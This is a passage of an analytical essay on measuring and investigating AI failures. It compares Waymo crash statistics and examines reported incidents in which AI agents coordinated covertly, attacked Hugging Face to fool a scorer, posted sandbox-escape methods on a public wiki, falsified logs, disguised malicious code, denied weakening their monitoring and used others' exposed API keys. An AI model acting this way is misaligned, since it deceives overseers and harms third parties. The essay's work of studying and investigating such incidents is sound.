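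Critics are right to ask for checks on a company that evaluates its own safety. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can redo the calculation. But no national rule requires operators to disclose mileage, and Waymo's competitors release little or none, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. Such comparisons can also show a driverless fleet doing worse than human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco with human ride-hailing and found fewer crashes per mile for Waymo but considerably more for its rival Cruise.

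A human-driven car always contains somebody who can get hurt, while about half of the driverless cars that crash are empty. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments are down by the same 82%. That answers most of the objection, but it doesn't account for the miles robotaxis drive empty, which private cars don't drive. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger, an 82% reduction per mile driven is a 64% reduction per mile of passenger travel.

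The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison legitimate because that is how people actually drive, but they add that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The baseline also can't match every driving condition. For instance, human crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages.

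### Deaths and reconstructed crashes

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small. According to IIHS figures, human drivers in the study's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, the fleet would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes by the end of 2024. Waymo reported none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

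At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. That distance is close to what RAND calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death. Waymo's rate would be clearly lower than the human one only if it had been in at most one fatal crash. Three of its crashes are categorized as involving serious injury or death, and the published totals don't separate the fatal ones.

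Reconstructing past crashes provides evidence about fatal collisions without waiting for automated vehicles to be involved in them. Engineers work out how each vehicle moved in a fatal crash between human drivers, rebuild the scene in a simulator, and replace one of the drivers with the automated driver. They can test whether it would have caused the same conflict as the driver at fault, perhaps by running a red light, or whether it would have avoided the crash in the other driver's place. Waymo reports that in simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all the crashes in the first role and 82% in the second.

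The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that stops at red lights never creates that conflict. The second depends on how the other driver would have reacted to a car that braked earlier, which the records of the original crash can't show. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an early company paper, listed the limits of simulation and assumptions about human responses among its main uncertainties. A collection of human crashes also contains none of the crashes that only a machine would cause, and better simulation wouldn't fill that gap.

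### The freeway ban

Waymo began driverless passenger service on freeways in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo software director pointed out that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds, and that construction and police activity can also differ there.

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway sections at least 13 times. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the software sometimes missed the closure signs and sometimes prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. A robotaxi recall generally means a software change. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

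The repair didn't fix the problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* cites a recall filing that lists eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

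California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide the same day, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed lanes, and the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. The other followed a crash in May. A car had stopped for an officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, then driven on and hit another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault by early November.

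### How both can be true

None of this contradicts the 82% reduction in injury crashes, which covers only surface streets. Even if Waymo had included freeways, the miles with closed-lane incidents in the autumn would have counted as safe, because the incidents caused no collisions. Even ten injury crashes from those incidents would have lowered the reduction only from 82.1% to 81.2%.

None of the eleven incidents ended in a collision, but that is not very reassuring either. If the incidents were independent, the chance that the next one ends in a collision, possibly with workers on foot, could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Three of the cars entered the same closure, so the evidence is weaker still.

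Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Whether that description is fair depends on how many closures its cars handled correctly. But the regulator had good reason to act without that number, because the failure recurred after the company said it had dealt with the problem. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for passing stopped buses, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations now under investigation came after that fix. A repair, like any other update, needs its own evidence that it works.

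The ban fits this evidence rather well, because it stopped the freeway driving, where the fault was, and left the street service, which the good record covers.

Crash rates also miss harm from cars that stop, such as a robotaxi that stalls in front of an ambulance. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, the campaigner Hatlestad (2026) complains that California makes Waymo report how long its cars block the road, but that the company has redacted the figures as confidential. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether these blockages are a rare nuisance or a serious problem.

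### What makes a failure rate measurable

People can argue over Waymo's exact percentage only because evaluators of driverless cars have three things that evaluators of most software agents lack. The first is a natural unit of exposure, the mile. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year while crashes per million miles fell, and a reader can reconcile the two facts by taking mileage into account. An agent's "task" may be one email or a week of programming, so comparing failure rates per task across different jobs means little.

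Crashes are also visible, and the law requires operators to report them. A wrong refund is harder to notice, and the shop that paid it usually doesn't have to report it. Finally, the police have counted crashes by human drivers for decades, but few shops have measured how often their clerks make mistakes.

A shop can build some of this itself. It can count refunds instead of tool calls, and have an auditor recheck a random sample without knowing whether a clerk or the agent made each refund. Both are then judged by the same definition of an error, and neither benefits from mistakes going unreported.

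The human baseline also has to reflect the same mix of work the agent does, just as Waymo matches its human baseline to the streets its cars drive on. Suppose clerks get 1% of simple complaints and 5% of disputed ones wrong, and handle equal numbers of each. Their overall error rate is 3%. If nine in ten of the complaints the agent handles are simple, the right baseline is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. An agent with a 2% error rate would look better than the clerks at 3%, but they would make fewer errors than the agent on the same mix of complaints.

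The closed lanes suggest also counting the times the agent goes where it shouldn't, whether or not it causes harm. For the refund agent, that might mean opening another customer's account or trying to pay back more than the order's price. These events don't change the error rate if the final refund is right, but they are often easy to find in a log, and the shop can look for them before anyone loses money.

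## Investigations of single incidents

Counting failures does little to explain one that happened only once. Suppose a shop discovers that its agent refunded 6,000 dollars for a 60-dollar kettle. The shop has no similar cases to average, but it still has to find the cause in order to choose the right fix.

An investigator should first copy the records, since logs get overwritten and an engineer may repair the fault before anyone has saved the evidence. If an agent paid a customer $6,000 instead of $60, for example, the investigator then combines the agent's log, the payment service's records and the customer's emails into a single timeline. The hard part is choosing between possible causes, which requires looking for a trace that only one of them would leave. If the order database had started giving prices in cents and the agent read 6000 as dollars, that figure should first appear in the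 log in the database's response. If the customer hid an instruction in her complaint, it should first appear in her message. If the model wrote the wrong number, it should first appear in the agent's own output, after everything the agent had read said 60.

Suppose an agent overpaid after a database returned a price without its unit. The investigator can regenerate the agent's next step a hundred times with that answer and a hundred times with the price given in dollars. If the agent overpays in 30 of the first hundred reruns and none of the second, the missing unit was very probably a cause. Reruns are much less useful when the suspected cause is chance. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it in a hundred reruns is only about 1%, so a hundred correct payments wouldn't rule it out.

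The database's switch to cents is only part of the explanation. The payment program should also have refused a refund of a hundred times the price, and if it had, the new format would have caused no loss.

### Which records to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a framework for investigating single incidents. They sort the factors that can cause an incident into three types. System factors come from how developers built and configured the agent, such as its training data. Contextual factors come from the agent's situation, such as a prompt injection, which is an instruction someone has hidden in text the agent will read. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

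The types overlap. For example, reading 6000 as dollars is a cognitive error that the context made likely. The types work better as a checklist than as a way to assign blame, because an investigator who finds a hidden instruction still has to ask why the agent obeyed it.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools, so that they can tell which factors contributed to an incident. Reports based on public information usually lack the most useful items, such as the agent's written reasoning or its browsing history, because these may be sensitive. The framework therefore separates what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and hand over on request. Information about tools is easy to forget. The shop's log, for example, records that the database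 returned 6000, but not that its supplier had changed the format the day before.

### Inside OpenAI's records

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an internal OpenAI server, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

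The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They obtained about 1,300 logs, including the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the server. They could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data, but they could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

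On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 logs, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only part of the episode. To test the coverage, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then provided nearly 1,200 logs, chosen by a simple search for any use of the board. With these, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more.

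With one unexplained message in a sample of 100, up to 4.7% of all the messages could have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. METR believes its agents wrote "well over 95%" of them, which is slightly more than the sample alone can support. The coverage is still very good, and the test is easy to copy. The shop could pick 100 refunds at random from its bank statement and look for the matching tool calls in the agent's logs. It has to start from the bank statement because starting from the logs wouldn't show which ones are missing.

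### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The timeline counts against the more obvious explanation, that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of finding each other on 8 July, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and the mass attack began only on 11 July. But they believed the scoring program would read their logs and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness.

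METR also had a model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and judged it the main motive for around 60%. But 89 also showed an interest in solutions or other agents' logs, and nobody had time to check the labels carefully. The timeline is better evidence, because an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it.

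OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags. An investigator who had only the test's configuration and a list of the agents' actions would have struggled to explain the attack, because the agents' false belief appears only in what they wrote.

It is harder to establish why the agents were trying to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and METR thinks that impossible tasks led agents to look for other ways to pass. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) cites a figure from OpenAI's own report that is consistent with this explanation. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so a task in that group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as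 one outside it.

The difference is very large, but agents with hard tasks probably also ran for longer and so had more time to discover the board. Giving the same agents solvable tasks and equally long runs would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time. The investigators couldn't run this test because they had no access to the main model.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the impossible tasks and the shared server are contextual factors, and the belief in a strict scorer is a cognitive one. The investigation covered system factors least. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of what happened, but OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude the effects of training from the investigation.

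### Coordination or coincidence

Hundreds of copies of one model may do the same thing at the same time without coordinating, because similar ideas occur to all of them. METR could often tell whether agents had copied each other or acted independently by tracing what each had read. For example, agents began to set up personal mailboxes on the message board. The first appeared on 9 July and the second about five hours later, but METR believes the second agent had the idea independently, because in its reasoning it described inventing a new convention to solve a problem of its own. A later agent was clearly copying, because it inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would use the new convention before making its own.

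Two findings are stronger evidence of coordination than shared habits are. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own test runs, because the results might help the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree, although some of the volunteers already thought they had failed.

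METR is less sure that this organisation achieved much. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and some of the coordination may have distracted them.

When the attack took off, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined in. This is alarming, but it doesn't measure how often the model attacks strangers. The 1,200 agents that used the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and those active on it were mostly already cooperating to cheat. METR's logs cover only agents that used the board, so they can't be used to compare those agents with the rest.

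A large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. It also could not determine what the agents did with the administrator access they gained on the internal server the next day. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done worse things under other circumstances.

### Outsiders find a German wiki

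The second investigation began without inside information, when members of the Nightingale Collective, a safety nonprofit, searched the open internet for traces of AI agents in late August 2026. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked an AI model what kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to. The model's suggestions led them to DSEWiki, a German wiki for programmers that hardly anyone had edited in ten years. Agents had filled it with messages in May and June.

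Investigators reconstructed roughly 18,000 posts from a wiki's public edit histories, including pages that a moderator had since deleted. Agents answering timed questions about American statistics had used the wiki to trade answers and share ways around their restrictions. When they noticed the moderator at work, they made backup copies.

The researchers had three main clues about who wrote the posts. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* adds that 98.5% of the edits on DSEWiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and that 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki on 26 June. A prankster could have chosen the names and rented the servers, since Azure has many customers.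 The visits would be much harder to fake. They suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about the posts, though not necessarily that OpenAI's agents had written them.

Accounts differ on whether those visits came before or after the activity stopped. Nolan writes that it stopped abruptly after the visits, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. In noze's timeline, the activity stopped on 22 June, four days before the visits. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays the original Reuters story, also puts the visits after the activity. If the visits came later, they can't explain why the activity stopped, but they are consistent with employees investigating what the agents had done.

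Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own. The company called the episode an instance of misalignment, meaning that the system had not followed human intentions, but did not say when it had learned of the episode. Unnamed sources told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

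The counts in these reports vary mainly because they measure different things:

- 18,000 is the number of messages on all the wikis in the original investigation, though Ars Technica assigns them all to DSEWiki.
- 17,000 is roughly the number of edits on DSEWiki alone. Reuters and Nolan say "more than 15,000".
- 13,000 is the approximate number of edits in the busiest week, which began on 16 June.
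- 3,700 is the number of distinct names. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent can use several names and several can share one.

The reports also differ on what the agents were supposed to be doing. Ars Technica says the work was probably a test of hacking ability, while Willison and noze describe timed web research. The quoted posts, in which agents ask each other which American state comes next in a series of questions, fit web research much better. The researchers don't know whether the agents were being trained or tested.

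### Why that wiki?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many short-lived agents ended up on the same forgotten website. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. noze suggests that copies of one model tend to make the same choice when given the same problem, much as two strangers trying to meet in a city may both think of the same landmark.

If training led the agents to choose the wiki, later agents should have gone straight to it, and a copy of the model saved before May should show no preference for it. If the model tends to choose the wiki even without that training, the older copy should too. OpenAI could check this against its logs and stored models, but the public posts don't contain enough evidence to settle it.

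OpenAI says the wiki episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, and the Nightingale researchers also believe that different agents were involved. The two incidents could still have a common cause. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the breach had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that agents in AISI's security exercise, most of them running Anthropic's Mythos 5, also turned a public code repository into a shared message board. Something peculiar to OpenAI's training therefore can't fully explain the behaviour.

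### Later finds on other sites

Within hours of Nightingale publishing its data, other people were using it to look for more agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own agent search for the odd names and phrases that appeared in the DSEWiki posts. A volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Nightingale also added ten sites to its report. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of its researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the new findings point to activity both before and after the period first reported.

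Most of these finds are much weaker evidence than DSEWiki. They often consist of a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers can't trace most of them to a company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at the time. After the report came out on 4 September, anybody could also imitate the agents' style as a joke. Edit histories offer a partial check, because posts made before that date can't be imitations based on the report.

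Because the volunteers search for similar names and phrases, they would also miss an agent that uses different ones. The 14 websites they found are therefore not an estimate of how widespread such activity is.

### Inside logs and outside traces

| | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | About 1,300 internal logs and over 70,000 messages and files | About 18,000 public posts |
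| Agents' written reasoning | Available to the investigators | Not available |
| Who set the scope | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | The researchers |
| Who ran the agents | Known from the start | Inferred, then confirmed by OpenAI |
| Can others repeat the analysis? | No | Yes, from published data |

Traces visible to outsiders are good evidence that something happened, but they reveal little about why. On 20 June, one agent posted a way around its network restrictions, and fourteen minutes later another reported that it had worked. Outsiders can't verify the second agent's report, while OpenAI could look up what that agent did. noze also states that nobody had instructed these agents to collaborate. That may be right, but posts alone can't establish what instructions an agent received.

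Investigators can answer such questions from inside logs, but the company decides who sees those logs. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report and limited it to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Nolan quotes several critics of this arrangement, including Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, who compares it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Another, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, points out that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. METR partly concedes this. It says the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

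The criticism is strongest on scope. METR could not investigate the earlier message boards or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and its report doesn't mention the wiki. The complaint about access to evidence is weaker, because OpenAI supplied nearly complete logs for the central week once METR's test showed that the first set was inadequate.

### What delay destroys

OpenAI had early warnings. According to noze, a security alert on 27 June flagged unusual network activity, and responders correctly traced it to evaluations but decided there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the internal server caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI closed the weakness it found and restarted its experiments on 7 July.

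According to Forlini, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had realised that it was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had the best records of the attack but didn't know that it should check them. On 20 July, nine days after the mass attack began, it found evidence that its agents were the attackers.

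Some evidence was already gone by then. When OpenAI repaired the server on 6 July, it switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message the agents had left on the old one. METR saw only one log from before that date. The repair was sensible, but copying the old server first would have preserved the messages. The German wiki also lost evidence over time because it does not keep very short edits, so the researchers could not recover some of the deleted pages.

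Hugging Face's logs were a valuable second source. Steptoe reports that the company recovered about 17,600 agent actions from them. A victim's logs can confirm what an agent did, though not why. METR's logs, for instance, show the agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

Steptoe also suggests that notes left by agents could become evidence in court, because a party to an American lawsuit may have to hand over stored data as well as documents. A company that expects a dispute therefore has another reason to save the notes.

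### Records that an agent can alter

In the Hugging Face case, some agents had learned to make their logs, which investigators normally assume are accurate, show false commands or results. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 logs, about 7% of the total, and discovered it only on the third visit. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another. Agents also tried to delete or rewrite existing log entries, but METR did not see any succeed.

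These findings are only partly reassuring. METR's automated search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, and a completely successful alteration would leave nothing to find. METR argues that it would have expected to see attempts of intermediate quality if any agent had managed such an alteration. The argument is reasonable, though it depends on the agents having practised during the period METR studied.

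The message board has a similar weakness. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had administrator access to the system it ran on and could probably have deleted messages. METR considers it unlikely that they did, because it saw only failed attempts at deletion and the agents had little reason to delete anything.

Investigators lost more evidence to ordinary faults than to tampering. The agents' working environments sometimes reset themselves, which erased the records of an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The logs also lacked exact times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. METR tested this method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, which is close enough to be harmless, but the worst was off by nine hours, and an error of hours could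 make an effect appear to come before its cause.

A shop can avoid most of these problems by having its payment program send a copy of every request to a machine that the agent can't access. Investigators can then use any discrepancy between the agent's log and the copies as evidence.

### The agent as a witness

An agent's own account of an incident can be false. Ash, for example, wrongly reported that a secret was gone. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the monitoring of its own work and then falsely denied doing so.

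An agent can give a false account without intending to deceive. The agent that founded the message board concluded in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but METR's timeline suggests that most of them joined in after finding the founder's posts.

The reliability of an agent's writing as evidence depends partly on whom it was writing for. During the attack, one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it as temporary diagnostics to mislead people who might otherwise have stopped it. In their private reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. METR searched for agents manipulating this reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, apparently because the agents assumed that the scorer would look only at their actions. Their reasoning is therefore fairly good evidence in this case.

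The investigators also had to rely on an AI system's account of the logs. Most logs were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an average of two million tokens, one person would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300. METR therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation.

Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the "diagnostics" episode did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

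People can check a quoted message or a traced assignment against the original. The finding that agents very rarely tried to hide from humans is much less secure, because it depends on Sol having recognised such attempts across 1,300 logs. A model from another developer could reread a sample of the logs, and planting a few such attempts in them would show how often Sol misses them.

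## Incident catalogues and company disclosures

Investigating a failure can explain it, but showing that the same kind of failure recurs takes a collection of cases. In September 2026, the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had picked up API keys, which are passwords for software, that people had left exposed online. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the keys to query a public FBI site for crime statistics. A week later, OpenAI published a similar case, in which a model looking up earnings in a California county had used somebody else's exposed key. Either case alone could be a quirk of one task, but together they give the shop a good reason to leave an exposed key in its sandbox and see whether its refund agent uses it.

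A collection can't show how often agents fail, because the number of published cases is the product of four things:

published cases = opportunities to fail × failure rate × share noticed × share published

Catalogues usually reflect only the product of the failure rate and the share of failures that people notice. If the failure rate halves while that share rises eightfold, four times as many incidents are catalogued even though the agents have improved.

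### METR's 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It listed 44 cases in June 2026, before the July disclosures about Hugging Face, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours still cited that number in August.

METR took 18 of the cases from its own capability tests, where it had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Two more came from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share doesn't show that its models misbehave more than others, since a company that published nothing would have contributed no public cases.

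METR grades each case on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the cases within each level, and seven of those cases came from its own system card.

In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This holds for the catalogued cases, but an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not have been included. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

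### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely for *The Agent Incident Registry*. They collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record has a source and a supporting verbatim quotation. One person assigned the labels and a second, who could see them, checked them all, so the check was not independent.

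The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as actual harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, which counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

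Actual harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but that share mostly reflects the mix of reports. Researchers' demonstrations and reports of weaknesses make up 285 records, only five of which involve harm. The other 202 are attacks and failures in use, and 179 of them involve harm. If researchers published twice as many findings of the same kind, the overall share would fall to about 24% even if no agent had become safer.

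The same problem affects comparisons between agents. The table covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted and shows how many involve harm.

| How independently the agent acted | All records | Attacks and failures in use | Researchers' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for important steps | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
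| Partly autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Across all records, fully autonomous agents look more than six times as dangerous as assistants. Most of that difference disappears within each of the other two columns. The records about assistants are mostly researchers' findings, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents come from attacks and failures in use. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but these records can't show it.

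Overlap between sources can sometimes indicate how many events all of them missed. If two independent lists of 100 and 80 events share 20, the first list contains a quarter of the second and so probably about a quarter of all events, which puts the total at about 400. Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicates in their sources can't be used to count undisclosed events, because the sources were not random samples. This method would probably underestimate the total, because every source tends to include the famous incidents and miss the obscure ones.

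### Finding gaps in tests

The registry is more useful for finding what a test leaves out, since that doesn't require knowing how common a failure is. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a security test that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the text that a tool returns. The cases correspond to office assistants, browser agents and coding agents, which are three of the registry's twelve "surfaces", or parts of a system where a failure can arise. The registry also contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did actual harm, and InjecAgent doesn't cover any failures of this kind.

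Many of the 92 records are failures of physical machines that don't use generative AI. A generative agent acted in 38 of them, and 34 of those caused harm, about 40% of the 81 harmful records for such agents. A developer who tested only for hidden instructions would therefore miss this kind of failure. InjecAgent was designed to test for hidden instructions, so this is a fault only if somebody treats a good score as evidence of general safety. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in the results of such comparisons.

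To cover these failures, they suggest varying the workload, stored data, permissions and recovery from faults. The shop could test what its agent does when the payment service fails halfway through a refund. The agent's original mistake, refunding a kettle that another seller had supplied, didn't involve an attacker either.

### Transcripts that users post

Many failures never reach a newspaper or a security advisory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for them on X, where people post screenshots of their agents' behaviour. It defines scheming as an agent's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users don't share. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only disobedient or only covert.

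The catalogue draws on 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. An inexpensive model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 got at least 5, which requires clear evidence and no equally plausible innocent explanation. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

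The total depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182 incidents, because 516 scored exactly 5. On 52 posts that the researchers had also scored, Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than the two human scorers agreed with each other. But a sample of 52 is too small to detect a low rate of false alarms. If Claude wrongly accepted one in 500 irrelevant posts, those errors would account for about 365 of the 895.

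Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. In one exception, someone asked an agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury for a small payment, and it sent tokens worth about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think poor judgment may explain the more severe cases better than scheming does. In another case, Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. So if a clerk must approve large refunds, the shop should record that approval where the agent can't write.

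### Why the reports rose fivefold

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. This may be because agents became more likely to misbehave, people used them more, or users became more likely to post about failures.

To see how much of the 4.9-fold rise general attention could explain, the researchers also counted posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI, which rose 1.3-fold. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise by 1.7 leaves a 2.9-fold rise to explain. But about 99.5% of the screened posts did not qualify as credible incidents, so their growth is a poor measure of how willing agent operators are to report failures.

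Neither count is adjusted for growth in the use of agents. If use tripled over the five months, it would explain the remaining rise even if the agents behaved no worse. This is plausible, since OpenClaw and several models better suited to agents came out during the study, and Anthropic has said that the number of Claude Code users doubled in early 2026. The rise is far too large to be a chance fluctuation in the daily counts, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list all the explanations and say that their method can't reliably track how prone models are to scheme.

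A partial test would be to count monthly incidents for a single model that nobody has updated. If reports about it also rose, the cause would have to be something other than a change in the model, such as more use, harder tasks or more posting about incidents. Dividing the count by the number of sessions would remove the effect of greater use.

Catalogues also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD's monitor, which is based on news reports, entered this whole study as a single event, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the treatment of repeated failures as an unsolved problem. It also reports disagreement about near misses, which the AI Incident Database includes but the OECD's definition of an incident does not.

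### OpenAI's published cases

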